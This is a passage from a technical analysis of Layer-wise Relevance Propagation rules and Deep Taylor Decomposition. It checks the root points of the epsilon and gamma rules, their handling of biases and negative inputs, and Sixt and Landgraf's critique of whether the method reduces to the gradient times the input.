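Here $T$ collects all the higher-order terms. The epsilon rule then divides this change in proportion to the contributions $a_j w_{jk}$.

This formula uses the slope at the actual data, whereas DTD uses the slope at the reference point, so Sixt and Landgraf's objection does not apply in the same form. With a bias of −1, the slope at the example neuron's actual total is 1, the first-order part is 2, and the true change in output is 1, so $T$ must be −1. The hinge affects the remainder instead of making the slope zero. A ReLU has no Taylor series across its hinge, so Deng and colleagues suggest thinking of softplus, a smooth approximation to it. The account also covers curved activation functions such as the sigmoid, where the DTD argument about two linear pieces does not help.

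For such functions, Deng and colleagues object that the rule spreads $T$ over the inputs in the same proportions as the first-order part, regardless of which inputs caused the curvature. They expect the damage to be limited, since the higher-order terms of a single layer are much smaller than those of a whole network. They also object to the zero baseline because it favours inputs with large values. For an active ReLU neuron without a bias, $T$ is zero and the formula reduces to the messages $a_j w_{jk}$. With a bias, the match is no longer exact because the bias stays in the rule's denominator, and Deng and colleagues note that they recover the first-order term only when they leave the bias out.

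Deng and colleagues drop $\varepsilon$ at the start of the derivation as a small quantity that does not affect the result in normal numerical cases, which leaves LRP-0. They also leave the epsilon rule out of their experiments because, they say, others had shown it to be equivalent to multiplying the gradient by the input. Dropping $\varepsilon$ changes the messages by a tenth of a percent for a neuron whose output is a thousand times $\varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$, it overstates them by a quarter for the example neuron and makes them six times as large as they should be for a neuron with an output of 0.1. Deng and colleagues also credit the rule with a low approximation error, a property they liken to completeness, meaning that the shares add up to the change in output. LRP-0 has this property, but once $\varepsilon$ is comparable to the activations, the epsilon rule's shares fall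 short by the zero-order term, which appears in the expansion at $\delta a$ but not in theirs.

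## At which point is the gamma rule a Taylor expansion?

At the reference point of the epsilon rule, every input has shrunk by the same factor. The gamma rule needs a search in which inputs with positive weights shrink faster than the rest. Samek and colleagues give the direction of that search, which they credit to *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*:

$$v_j = (1 + \gamma)\, a_j \text{ if } w_{jk} > 0, \qquad v_j = a_j \text{ otherwise}$$

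The search starts at the actual activations and stops at the hinge. Samek and colleagues give the line the search follows but not the coordinates of its endpoint. We need those coordinates to check whether the endpoint is a possible input.

### From the direction to the root

Multiplying the direction by the weights gives $v_j w_{jk} = a_j (w_{jk} + \gamma w_{jk}^+)$. The line-search formula then becomes

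$$R_{j \leftarrow k} = \frac{a_j (w_{jk} + \gamma w_{jk}^+)}{\sum_i a_i (w_{ik} + \gamma w_{ik}^+)}\, R_k$$

This is the gamma rule for a neuron without a bias. Its denominator is $D = (1 + \gamma) P - N$.

The distance to walk is $t = a_k / D = (P - N)/D$. An input with a positive weight ends at $1 - (1 + \gamma)\, t$ times its activation, and an input with a negative weight ends at $1 - t$ times its activation. Putting in $t$ and simplifying gives

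$$\tilde a_j = \frac{\gamma N}{D}\, a_j \text{ if } w_{jk} > 0, \qquad \tilde a_j = \frac{\gamma P}{D}\, a_j \text{ if } w_{jk} < 0$$

At this point the positive contributions add up to $\gamma N P / D$ and the negative ones to $-\gamma N P / D$, so the neuron's output is zero.

For the example neuron, with $P = 3$ and $N = 1$, setting $\gamma = 1$ gives $D = 5$. The first two activations shrink to a fifth of their original values and the third to three fifths, so the root point is (0.4, 0.2, 0.6). Its distances from the data point are 1.6, 0.8 and 0.4 along the three inputs. Multiplying these by the weights gives the messages (1.6, 0.8, −0.4), which add up to 2, the neuron's whole relevance.

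At $\gamma = 0$ both factors are zero, so the root point is the origin and the rule is LRP-0. As $\gamma$ goes to infinity, the factor for positive weights approaches $N/P$ and the factor for negative weights approaches 1. The root point then approaches that of the z-plus rule, where inputs with negative weights keep their actual values.

The roots in between lie on a straight line. For any $\gamma$, the gamma root is the z-plus root multiplied by

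$$s = \frac{\gamma P}{\gamma P + a_k}$$

which rises from 0 toward 1 as $\gamma$ grows. For the example neuron:

| γ | Root point | Messages | Distance from the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (LRP-0) | (0, 0, 0) | (2, 1, −1) | 2.45 |
| 0.25 | (0.18, 0.09, 0.27) | (1.82, 0.91, −0.73) | 2.16 |
| 1 | (0.4, 0.2, 0.6) | (1.6, 0.8, −0.4) | 1.83 |
| 10 | (0.63, 0.31, 0.94) | (1.38, 0.69, −0.06) | 1.54 |
| ∞ (z-plus) | (0.67, 0.33, 1) | (1.33, 0.67, 0) | 1.49 |

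Samek and colleagues describe the gamma root as relatively close to the data and say this is why the rule gives better explanations than LRP-0. The table supports them on the comparison with LRP-0. For every bias-free neuron, no coordinate of the root moves away from the data as $\gamma$ rises. But at $\gamma = 0.25$, the default in two LRP software libraries described below, the root of this neuron has moved only 27% of the way from the origin to the z-plus root. No value of $\gamma$ gives the nearest root, which is the w-squared root at a distance of 1.15.

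### Conserving relevance where the epsilon rule absorbs it

The gamma search ends on the hinge, so the zero-order term is zero and the messages add up to $R_k$ for every $\gamma$. Within that fixed total, $\gamma$ reduces both the positive relevance of supporting inputs and the negative relevance of inhibiting inputs, whereas $\varepsilon$ changes the total but keeps the proportions between the inputs the same.

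The two rules also differ in which neurons they affect. The epsilon point depends on the neuron's output, but the two factors of the gamma root depend only on $\gamma$ and on the ratio of $N$ to $P$, so multiplying all the activations by ten does not change them. The following table shows the fraction of each activation that remains at the reference point, for the four neurons used earlier to illustrate absorption:

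| P | N | ε = 0.5, all inputs | γ = 1, supporting inputs | γ = 1, inhibiting inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 | none active |
| 3 | 2.9 | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 | none active |
| 30 | 20 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

The gamma rule separates the first two neurons, which the epsilon rule treats alike. The first row has no opposing inputs, so the root is the origin and the messages are those of LRP-0. In the second row, the contributions nearly cancel, and the root is close to the data. In the last row, where the inputs also conflict strongly, the gamma root is at half the supporting activations.

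So the gamma root is not always close to the data. When no inhibiting input is active, the gamma root is the origin for every $\gamma$, and so is the z-plus root. The search only lowers inputs, so it cannot reach a root that requires activating an inactive inhibiting input, even if that root is nearer.

For the near-cancelling neuron with activations (2, 1, 2.9) and a relevance of 0.1, LRP-0 gave messages of up to 2.9 in size. The gamma rule with $\gamma = 1$ gives 0.13, 0.06 and −0.09, which still sum to 0.1. Unlike LRP-0, the gamma rule limits the messages in a neuron without a bias. The supporting inputs together receive less than $1 + 1/\gamma$ times $R_k$, and the inhibiting inputs together receive less than $1/\gamma$ times $R_k$ in size. These limits are $2R_k$ and $R_k$ at $\gamma = 1$. At $\gamma = 0.25$ they are $5R_k$ and $4R_k$, which still allows a good deal of cancellation between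 messages.

Gamma messages also shrink smoothly to zero as the neuron's output $a_k$ does, because $t = a_k / D$ goes to zero as long as $\gamma P$ does not. The epsilon rule is smooth in the same way, but it gets this smoothness by absorbing some of the relevance.

### Does the root stay inside the input domain?

Samek and colleagues state that LRP-0, LRP-epsilon and LRP-gamma all correspond to root points with positive components, and they use this to justify applying the three rules in layers that receive ReLU outputs. "Non-negative" would be more exact than "positive", since the point for LRP-0 is the origin. Sixt and Landgraf disagree about the gamma rule, writing in a footnote that it can lead to root points outside the ReLU's input domain.

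For a neuron without a bias, Samek and colleagues are right. $D$ equals $a_k + \gamma P$, which is positive whenever the neuron is active, so $\gamma N / D$ and $\gamma P / D$ are both nonnegative. Neither can exceed 1, because an active neuron has $N < P$. At the reference point, every input therefore lies between zero and its actual value.

A bias changes the point. If it stays out of the denominator, as in the original line search, the distance to walk is $t = (P - N + b_k)/D$ and the two factors become

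$$\frac{\gamma N - (1 + \gamma)\, b_k}{D} \text{ for } w_{jk} > 0, \qquad \frac{\gamma P - b_k}{D} \text{ for } w_{jk} < 0$$

With a negative bias, both factors are larger than before but still below 1, so the root remains inside the domain. If the example neuron has a bias of −1 and $\gamma = 1$, the search ends at (1.2, 0.6, 0.8). A negative bias can put the epsilon point on the inactive side, but not the gamma point, because the gamma search always stops at the hinge.

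With a positive bias, the root can lie outside the domain. A bias of 1 raises the neuron's output to 3, and the search with $\gamma = 1$ first reaches zero output at (−0.4, −0.2, 0.4), where the two negative activations are impossible. The messages (2.4, 1.2, −0.6) still add up to 3, so checking conservation does not reveal this problem.

Small positive biases do no damage. As long as $D$ is positive, the root stays inside the domain if

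$$b_k \leq \frac{\gamma}{1 + \gamma}\, N$$

At $\gamma = 0$, this limit allows no positive bias. As $\gamma$ grows, it approaches $N$, the limit for the z-plus rule. For the example neuron, where $N = 1$, the limit at $\gamma = 1$ is 0.5. At that bias, the root is (0, 0, 0.5), on the edge of the domain. A bias of 1 is too large for any finite $\gamma$.

Sixt and Landgraf therefore reach a conclusion that holds for positive biases, but they give a different reason for it. They take the case $\gamma = 0$, write the root as

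$$\tilde x = x - \frac{x}{w^T x}\, R(x)$$

and say that it can become negative when the relevance $R(x)$ is large. Relevance does not belong in that position. If the factor $c_k$ in the relevance model is 5, the function to expand is five times as high and also five times as steep, so it reaches zero at the same place as before. Sixt and Landgraf's own formula for deep networks has the neuron's total $w^T x + b$ there, since $c_k$ cancels. With that total in place of $R(x)$, the root at $\gamma = 0$ is the origin if the bias is zero. When $w^T x$ is positive, the root has negative entries only if the bias is positive, however large the relevance is.

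They also print the search direction differently, as $1 + \gamma \mathbb{1}_{w \geq 0} \odot x$, where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The first term lacks the factor $x$. This is probably a misprint and not the source of the disagreement, because the formula in their footnote has $x$ as the direction at $\gamma = 0$. Taken literally, the printed formula would give the example neuron the direction (3, 2, 1) at $\gamma = 1$ and the messages (1.5, 1, −0.5), which differ from the gamma rule's. An input with zero activation would also receive relevance. At $\gamma = 0$ the direction would be (1, 1, 1) and the root (0, −1, −1), which is outside the domain even without a bias.

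### The bias as an extra input

Samek and colleagues use a different convention in their table of rules. They add an input number 0 whose activation is always 1 and whose weight is the bias. The gamma rule then multiplies the bias by $1 + \gamma$ if it is positive, as it does with any other weight, which gives the terms $b_k + \gamma b_k^+$ in the denominator of the full rule.

LRP software follows this convention too. Julia-XAI's *API Reference*, the manual of an LRP library for the Julia programming language, gives the gamma rule with $b + \gamma b^+$ in the denominator. Julia-XAI's *Developer Documentation* shows that the library implements LRP-0, LRP-epsilon and LRP-gamma as one generic formula. A function $\rho$ in that formula changes the weights and the bias in the same way, which is why the term appears. Zennit, a Python library, has an option for listing parameters that the rule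 should set to zero, and listing the bias there removes it from the denominator.

If we treat the bias as an input, we include a positive bias in $P$ and a negative one in $N$, and the bias-free formulas apply to the enlarged sums. All coordinates of the root are non-negative, whatever the sign of the bias. Under this convention, the claim by Samek and colleagues holds unconditionally for the gamma rule.

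The drawback is that the root point also changes the extra input, which should stay at 1. If the example neuron has a bias of 1 and $\gamma = 1$, then $P = 4$, $N = 1$ and the denominator is 7. The root point is (0.29, 0.14, 0.57), and the extra input drops to 0.14. No input to the real network can cause that drop, since the bias is a fixed part of the neuron. With the bias restored to 1, the neuron still outputs 0.86 at this point.

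The table compares the conventions at $\gamma = 1$. The neuron's relevance equals its output, which is 3 with the positive bias and 1 with the negative bias. The total is the neuron's value before the ReLU, computed with the true bias.

| Bias | Convention | Reference point | Total there | Messages to the inputs | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | left out | (−0.4, −0.2, 0.4) | 0 | (2.4, 1.2, −0.6) | 3 |
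| 1 | extra input | (0.29, 0.14, 0.57) | 0.86 | (1.71, 0.86, −0.43) | 2.14 |
| −1 | left out | (1.2, 0.6, 0.8) | 0 | (0.8, 0.4, −0.2) | 1 |
| −1 | extra input | (1, 0.5, 0.75) | −0.25 | (1, 0.5, −0.25) | 1.25 |

When the bias is positive, neither convention gives a reference point that is both a root and a point a ReLU layer can produce, as DTD requires. Leaving the bias out gives a root that no ReLU layer can produce. Treating the bias as an input gives a point that a ReLU layer can produce, on the active side where the expansion is valid, but this point is not a root. The leftover 0.86 is the share that goes to the bias.

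Leaving out a negative bias is clearly better from the standpoint of the theory, because the reference point is then a root inside the domain and the inputs receive exactly the neuron's relevance. If the bias is treated as an extra input, the point falls on the inactive side, where an expansion of the real neuron gives zero. The inputs then receive 1.25, offset by a message of −0.25 to the bias. Raising $\gamma$ moves this point closer to the hinge but never onto it. A user who applies the rule in its usual form to a network with negative biases is therefore not using the expansion that justifies it, even though DTD was derived for networks with such biases.

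The extra-input convention has a numerical advantage. Its denominator is $a_k$ plus $\gamma$ times the positive contributions, so it is never smaller than the neuron's output. If the bias is left out, the denominator $D$ can be zero, because a large positive bias can keep a neuron active even when $N$ exceeds $P$. Suppose the example neuron has activations (0.5, 0.5, 2) and a bias of 3. Its output is 2, but $P = 1$ and $N = 2$, so at $\gamma = 1$ the denominator is $2 - 2 = 0$. The search line is then parallel to the hinge and never meets it.

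### Negative inputs and negative outputs

All of this assumes that inputs are not negative. Samek and colleagues restrict the gamma rule to such inputs and recommend the w-squared or z-B rule for a first layer that receives pixel values. The reason is that the gamma rule enlarges positive weights in order to enlarge positive contributions, but a positive weight on a negative input lowers the neuron's total, so the rule enlarges a negative contribution instead.

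For example, a neuron with input activations (−1, −2), weights (1, −1) and zero bias has contributions of −1 and 2, so its output is 1. Its relevance is also 1.

| γ | Denominator | Root point | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | (0, 0) | (−1, 2) |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | (2, 2) | (−3, 4) |
| 1 | 0 | none | undefined |
| 2 | −1 | (−4, −4) | (3, −2) |

Increasing $\gamma$ from 0 to 0.5 makes the messages larger here, whereas for non-negative inputs it makes them smaller. At $\gamma = 1$ the search direction is parallel to the hinge. At $\gamma = 2$ the search has to go backwards to reach the hinge, and both messages have the wrong sign. The input that lowers the output receives a relevance of 3. The point (−4, −4) is still a root and the messages still add up to 1, so checking the root condition and conservation does not reveal the error.

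Libraries avoid division by zero by adding a small stabilizer to the denominator. Zennit's default is one millionth, with the same sign as the denominator. For ordinary neurons, the stabilizer only moves the reference point slightly off the hinge and absorbs a tiny share of relevance, as the epsilon rule would. But it does not fix the case $\gamma = 1$, where dividing by one millionth would turn a relevance of 1 into messages of about −2 million and +2 million.

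Leaky ReLU neurons cause a further difficulty. They multiply a negative total by a small factor $\alpha$ instead of replacing it by zero, so they can pass negative outputs to the next layer. In *Learning Domain Invariant Representations by Joint Wasserstein Distance Minimization*, Andéol, Kawakami and colleagues (2021) extended the gamma rule to negative inputs and outputs. They had trained a convolutional network with leaky ReLUs to form similar internal representations of images from different sources, and they used LRP with the extended rule to trace its predictions back to pixels and colour channels.

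Their formula treats the positive and negative parts of activations and weights separately. The products combine into a simpler form. Write $z_k$ for the neuron's total, including the bias as an extra input, and $(\cdot)^+$ and $(\cdot)^-$ for the positive and negative parts. Then

$$R_{j \leftarrow k} = \frac{a_j w_{jk} + \gamma\, (a_j w_{jk})^+}{\sum_{i} \big[ a_i w_{ik} + \gamma\, (a_i w_{ik})^+ \big]}\, R_k \quad \text{if } z_k > 0$$

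$$R_{j \leftarrow k} = \frac{a_j w_{jk} + \gamma\, (a_j w_{jk})^-}{\sum_{i} \big[ a_i w_{ik} + \gamma\, (a_i w_{ik})^- \big]}\, R_k \quad \text{if } z_k < 0$$

where the sums include the extra input. The generalised gamma rule enlarges contributions, not weights, and it enlarges those that have the same sign as the neuron's total. Andéol and colleagues describe this as giving priority to the contributions that agree with the output. For a positive total the denominator is $z_k + \gamma P$, and for a negative one it is $z_k - \gamma N$. In size it is never smaller than the total itself, so it cannot vanish while the neuron has a non-zero output.

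For the neuron with inputs (−1, −2), the generalised rule with $\gamma = 1$ gives the messages (−0.33, 1.33), which have the right signs and add up to 1. Andéol and colleagues define the rule by its formula, but the same line search also finds a root for it. The search direction has component $a_j (1 + \gamma)$ for each input whose contribution has the same sign as the total, and $a_j$ for the others. For this neuron, the root is (−0.67, −0.67).

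Without a bias, every input moves toward zero and keeps its sign. A pixel whose allowed range includes zero therefore stays within that range, so the root is also admissible in a first layer. A leaky ReLU is zero at the hinge and linear on either side, so the expansion is also exact for negative totals, with the roles of $P$ and $N$ exchanged.

Andéol and colleagues used $\gamma = 0.25$ in layers 1 to 17 and $\gamma = 0$ in layers 18 to 35. With $\gamma = 0$, the method reduces to the gradient times the input. They write that a positive $\gamma$ makes explanations more robust, which matters most in the first layers. Before applying the rule, they merged each batch-normalization layer, which rescales activations, into the neighbouring convolution. At max-pooling layers, which output the largest of several activations, they passed all the relevance to the largest one.

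Julia-XAI offers the original and generalised rules as separate options. An older release of Zennit listed only the original, but its current gamma rule is the generalised one. Zennit's documentation states that the two are equivalent when all inputs are positive. This is true for ReLU neurons, because a neuron with a negative total has no relevance to pass on, but not for a leaky neuron with a negative total. For example, if the example neuron has activations of (2, 1, 4), its total is −1, and with $\alpha = 0.1$ its output and relevance are −0.1. With $\gamma = 1$, the original rule gives messages of −0.2, −0.1 and 0.2, which assigns positive relevance to the one inhibiting input. The generalised rule gives 0.04, 0.02 and −0.16.

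## Does the argument survive when many layers are stacked?

The derivations of the epsilon and gamma reference points assume a single neuron whose relevance is its activation times a constant, $R_k = a_k c_k$. This holds for the output neuron, with $c_k = 1$. In lower layers, $c_k$ is computed by the backward pass through all the layers above, and it may change as the neuron's inputs move toward the reference point. If it does, the expanded function no longer matches the neuron's actual relevance.

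Samek and colleagues write the real relevance as $r_k(a)$, where $a$ stands for the activations just below neuron $k$. They distinguish this function from the relevance model, which replaces it with $a_k c_k$ and holds $c_k$ constant at its value for the actual data.

### The induction for the gamma rule

The defence of the model runs from the top of the network down. Suppose that it holds for the neurons $k$ of one layer, so that $R_k = a_k c_k$. Adding up the gamma messages that neuron $j$ receives from them, and pulling $a_j$ out of the sum, gives

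$$R_j = a_j c_j, \qquad c_j = \sum_k (w_{jk} + \gamma w_{jk}^+)\, \frac{\max\big(0, \sum_i a_i w_{ik}\big)}{\sum_i a_i (w_{ik} + \gamma w_{ik}^+)}\, c_k$$

The bias counts as an extra input here. The relevance of neuron $j$ is again its activation times a factor $c_j$, which depends on the activations only through the fraction. Two nested sums, here over $i$ and $k$, weaken that dependence, as in the induction for the z-plus rule, so Samek and colleagues treat $c_j$ as constant too. The same step then applies to the next layer down, and so on to the input.

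The start of the induction and the factoring are both exact. The approximation is to treat $c_j$ as constant. This step is repeated at every layer, each time using factors $c_k$ that were already assumed to be constant.

For a neuron without a bias, the sums $P$ and $N$ show how good the approximation is. Let

$$\varphi_k = (1 + \gamma)\, \frac{P - N}{(1 + \gamma) P - N}$$

A positive weight $w_{jk}$ then adds $w_{jk} \varphi_k c_k$ to $c_j$, and a negative one adds $w_{jk} \varphi_k c_k / (1 + \gamma)$. For an active neuron, $\varphi_k$ lies between 0 and 1. It is 1 if nothing opposes the neuron and close to 0 if the contributions nearly cancel. Differentiating shows that a small change $x$ in one contribution changes $\varphi_k$ by at most

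$$\frac{1 + \gamma}{\gamma} \cdot \frac{|x|}{P}$$

At $\gamma = 1$ this is twice the relative size of the change, and at $\gamma = 0.25$ it is five times. If a neuron has a thousand equal positive contributions, a one percent change in one of them is negligible for either $\gamma$. To that extent dilution does occur, and a larger $\gamma$ strengthens it.

### Moving all the inputs at once

However, the search for a reference point changes the inputs of neuron $k$. The other neurons in the same layer usually share those inputs, so their activations usually change too.

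A small network makes the effect visible. Let neuron A be the running example, with inputs (2, 1, 1), weights (1, 1, −1) and an output of 2. Neuron B receives the same inputs with weights (0, 1, 1), and its output is also 2. A ReLU output neuron computes $2a_A - a_B$, which is 2. With $\gamma = 1$, the output neuron has $P = 4$, $N = 2$ and $\varphi = 2/3$, so A receives a relevance of 2.67 and B receives −0.67. The factors are $c_A = 1.33$ and $c_B = -0.33$. (The 2015 model required positive factors, but a negative one does no harm in the line search, where $c_k$ cancels.)

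The gamma search for A's root ends at (0.4, 0.2, 0.6). The table follows the search and recomputes everything above A at each stop:

| Inputs | $a_A$ | $a_B$ | Network output | $c_A$ | Real relevance of A | Relevance model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 1) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.33 | 2.67 | 2.67 |
| (1.6, 0.8, 0.9) | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.21 | 1.81 | 2 |
| (1.2, 0.6, 0.8) | 1 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 1.33 |
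| (0.86, 0.43, 0.71) | 0.57 | 1.14 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.76 |
| (0.4, 0.2, 0.6) | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The factor $c_A$ is not constant here. It falls by almost a third by the halfway point of the search and reaches zero well before the end, because A weakens faster than its competitor B and the output neuron switches off.

With only two hidden neurons, the effect of each is barely diluted, so this is a hard case for the model. But a wider layer would not be enough to make the model hold. If we replace A and B with a hundred identical copies each and divide the copies' outgoing weights by a hundred, a change in any single copy has almost no effect on $c_A$. The search still moves all the copies together, though, so every value of $c_A$ in the table keeps its proportion to the first. The factor stays constant only if the supporting and opposing contributions to each neuron above shrink at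 about the same rate during the search. That is plausible in a wide layer of neurons that respond to different features, but it is an assumption about the trained network and does not follow from the nested sums.

If all the activations shrink by the same factor and there are no biases, $P$ and $N$ do keep their ratio and $\varphi_k$ stays exactly the same. The epsilon rule searches in just this direction. Samek and colleagues write that a similar induction works for it, and the factoring gives

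$$c_j = \sum_k w_{jk}\, \frac{a_k}{a_k + \varepsilon}\, c_k$$

Unlike $\varphi_k$, the fraction in this formula changes when all the activations shrink together. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the fraction for the output neuron is 2/2.5 = 0.8 at the data. At A's reference point, (0.4, 0.2, 0.2), the network's output is 0.4 and the fraction falls to 0.44, so $c_A$ drops from 1.6 to 0.89. The fraction is nearly constant only if the neurons above have outputs much larger than $\varepsilon$ both at the data and at the reference point. But a strong neuron's reference point is close to the origin, where the neurons above it also have small outputs.

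### LRP-0 and the gradient

For LRP-0 no dilution is necessary. Its denominator is the neuron's own output, bias included, so $a_k$ cancels and leaves

$$c_j = \sum_{k \text{ active}} w_{jk}\, c_k$$

This is the chain rule for a ReLU network. Starting from $c = 1$ at the output, it gives $c_j = \partial f / \partial a_j$ at every layer, where $f$ is the explained output. At the input layer,

$$R_i = x_i\, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

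LRP-0 through a whole ReLU network is therefore the gradient multiplied by the input, as Shrikumar and others pointed out in 2016. While the three neurons of the small network are active, it computes $2x_1 + x_2 - 3x_3$, so the gradient is (2, 1, −3) and the heatmap is (4, 1, −3). LRP-0 gets the same heatmap by adding the contributions passed down from the hidden layer, which are (4, 2, −2) from neuron A and (0, −1, −1) from neuron B.

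The induction is exact for LRP-0 as long as the inputs stay in one linear region. At the region's border, $c_j$ can jump. Samek and colleagues concede that, as a result, LRP-0 picks up the noise of shattered gradients in deep networks. The stacked argument is therefore most rigorous for LRP-0, which reproduces the gradient explanation that DTD was meant to improve on.

The other two rules give different heatmaps for the small network. With $\gamma = 1$, the gamma rule gives (2.13, 0.73, −0.87), which also adds up to 2. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the epsilon rule gives (2.56, 0.64, −1.92), exactly 64% of the gradient heatmap. The two are exactly proportional here because A and B happen to have the same output. In general, the epsilon rule keeps the same paths as the gradient but multiplies each path's contribution by $a_k/(a_k + \varepsilon)$ at every neuron along it, so paths through neurons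 with small outputs shrink the most.

### Expanding the real relevance instead of a model

Sixt and Landgraf examine what happens without the relevance model. They define DTD as a recursion that expands the real relevance functions one after another. In the present notation it is

$$R_j(a) = \sum_k \frac{\partial r_k}{\partial a_j}\big(\tilde a^{(k)}\big)\, \big(a_j - \tilde a^{(k)}_j\big)$$

where $\tilde a^{(k)}$ is the reference point for neuron $k$ and may depend on $a$. The recursion starts from the output neuron, whose relevance is the explained score. Each reference point must differ from the actual activations and lie in the same linear region of the function $r_k$. The second requirement comes from Taylor's theorem, since on the far side of a kink the slope can be anything and the error of a first-order expansion has no bound. Computing the recursion literally is expensive. At each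 reference point, the program has to run the layers above again and repeat their decomposition, and their pseudocode does this.

They prove in Proposition 1 that every admissible reference point for a layer's relevance function also lies in the linear region of the network from that layer up to the explained output. The proof is by induction from the top layer down. At the last layer, the relevance is the output, so the two regions coincide. One layer further down, the layer in between must map a reference point to a point that is admissible for the relevance function above, and that point lies in the network's linear region by the induction hypothesis.

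If this is right, splitting the expansion into layers gives no extra freedom in choosing reference points. One reason to avoid a single expansion of the whole network was that good reference points are hard to find, which Sixt and Landgraf attribute to the size of the linear regions. The number of regions can grow exponentially with depth, which leaves little room around each input. In the small network, A, B and the output neuron are all active in the region containing the input (2, 1, 1). The gamma search for A exits this region at (0.86, 0.43, 0.71), well before reaching the root.

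For the gamma rule the restriction is tighter still. Written out for $\gamma = 1$, the real relevance of A is

$$r_A = \frac{4 a_A\, (2a_A - a_B)}{4a_A - a_B}$$

This is a ratio, not a linear function, even while all three neurons are active. Its slopes are the same only at points where $a_A$ and $a_B$ have the same ratio. At a root of A, $a_A$ is zero, so no root meets this condition unless B is also zero there. Samek and colleagues can drop the higher-order terms because their model is piecewise linear, but the real relevance in a ReLU network is not necessarily piecewise linear.

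In their Proposition 4, Sixt and Landgraf reject the idea of removing the restriction with a smooth activation function such as softplus, which has no separate linear regions and so allows the theorem to use every reference point. Each layer's messages contain a derivative, and the recursion differentiates these messages again at the next layer down. After $n$ layers, the recursion contains derivatives of order $n$, and how such a chain behaves is unknown.

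### Reference points that stay put

Proposition 2 covers reference points that are locally constant, which means that they do not move when the activations change a little. In that case the recursion gives

$$R(x) = \nabla f(x) \odot (x - \tilde x)$$

for a root point $\tilde x$ of the input. With $\tilde x = 0$ this is the gradient times the input again.

The proof differentiates the recursion with the product rule. Each message is a slope times a distance $a_j - \tilde a_j$. Within a linear region the slope is constant, so its derivative is zero. The distance has a derivative of 1 with respect to $a_j$ because $\tilde a_j$ is constant. This leaves the layer's own slope times the slope of the relevance above it, and multiplying these from the top of the network down gives the gradient of $f$. The hidden layers' reference points don't appear in the result, so only the first layer's reference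 points affect the heatmap.

Sixt and Landgraf consider it valid, and even desirable, to keep the reference point fixed within each linear region, since a program would then need to search for it only once per region. The definition also lets the points jump from one region to the next. Sixt and Landgraf see a contradiction here, because DTD was supposed to be more stable than the gradient, yet a legitimate way of running it returns the gradient.

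LRP-0 falls under this proposition, because its reference point is always the origin. (Without biases, the origin is admissible as the limit of the points $\delta a$.)

The reference points of the epsilon and gamma rules move with the activations. Suppose the first activation of neuron A rises from 2 to 3, which keeps it active. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the epsilon point shifts from (0.4, 0.2, 0.2) to (0.43, 0.14, 0.14). With $\gamma = 1$, the gamma root shifts from (0.4, 0.2, 0.6) to (0.43, 0.14, 0.57). Both formulas contain the activations as well as sums over them, so any change in an active input moves the point. Proposition 2 therefore does not reduce either rule to the gradient. When the reference point moves, the recursion has an extra term, the derivative of that point, which Sixt and Landgraf cover in their Proposition 3.

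The abstract of their paper states the condition correctly, but the shorter claim "DTD is gradient times input" omits it. At the settings people use for the epsilon rule, however, the difference between the two methods can be small. If $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than the activations, the reference point stays close to the origin and hardly moves, and the damping factors are all near 1. The Lorenz-63 study described earlier found this resemblance in practice.

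### The test of the linear regions

The propagation rules don't guarantee that their reference points lie in the same linear region of the network as the input, so Sixt and Landgraf tested how often they do. Their network had three linear layers, each followed by a ReLU, with ten inputs and ten neurons per layer. They gave it random weights and non-positive biases, as DTD recommends, and did not train it. They argue that one counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim. They drew 1000 random inputs on which the network's output exceeded 0.1 and explicitly computed the reference points for LRP-0, the gamma rule with $\gamma = 1$, the w-squared rule and the z-plus rule. They then compared the network's gradient at each reference point with its gradient at the input.

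The test is lenient because equal gradients are necessary but not sufficient for two points to share a region. A path between them may still cross other regions. Proposition 1 requires 100% of the reference points to pass, but 38.70% did under the gamma rule, and every other rule also fell short. Sixt and Landgraf also found that, under the gamma rule, the network's output was the same at the reference point as at the input in 13.85% of cases. They remark that such a point cannot explain the output. They expect larger networks to do worse because these have more regions.

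Some shortfall was certain in advance. With negative biases, the origin cannot lie in the same region as an input that produces an output, as Sixt and Landgraf's counterexample shows. A root point of neuron $k$ lies on that neuron's hinge, which is at best the border of the region. DTD takes the slope from the active side, but a program that evaluates the gradient exactly at the hinge may get the slope from either side, depending on rounding.

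The percentages also depend on the program's step length, which the paper defines in two ways. In the text, it is the neuron's total before the ReLU divided by $\sum_i v_i w_{ik}$, as in the line search of 2015. In the pseudocode, the relevance $R_k$ replaces the total. The two agree only if $c_k = 1$. For neuron A, whose relevance is 2.67 and whose output is 2, the pseudocode would step past the root at (0.4, 0.2, 0.6) to (−0.13, −0.07, 0.47), a point outside the input domain where the neuron is inactive. Sixt and Landgraf checked their program against Captum, a widely used explanation library, and the relevances agreed to within $10^{-8}$. This confirms the heatmaps but is little evidence of where the points lie, because a step scaled by $R_k$ with the plain slope $w_{jk}$ gives the same messages as the correct step with the slope $w_{jk} c_k$.

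When a neuron has no relevance, its step length in the pseudocode is zero, so its reference point is the input itself, with the same gradient and the same output. The recursive definition excludes such points. Counting them would raise both percentages.

The claim that the points generally stay inside the region still fails, because the correctly computed gamma root of neuron A lies outside it even though the network has no biases. But the 38.70% figure comes from one untrained network and possibly from misplaced points, so it should not serve as an estimate for trained networks.

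### Does the model need the network's linear region?

A limited search found no published reply from the developers of LRP to Sixt and Landgraf's critique, which appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, but their earlier writing could support one. In their 2017 tutorial, Montavon and colleagues expand a "relevance neuron", a ReLU neuron with the constant $c_k$ built into its weights. Samek and colleagues expand the same function. Every point on its active side is a valid reference point, and the function does not change if a neuron elsewhere in the network switches off on the way there. On that reading, Proposition 1 applies to a different procedure, and the experiment tests a condition that LRP does not need to meet.

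This is correct as a description of what LRP computes. The algorithm never expands $r_k$ and never runs the upper layers at a reference point. Sixt and Landgraf's own program for the experiment also keeps the upper relevance at its value for the actual input.

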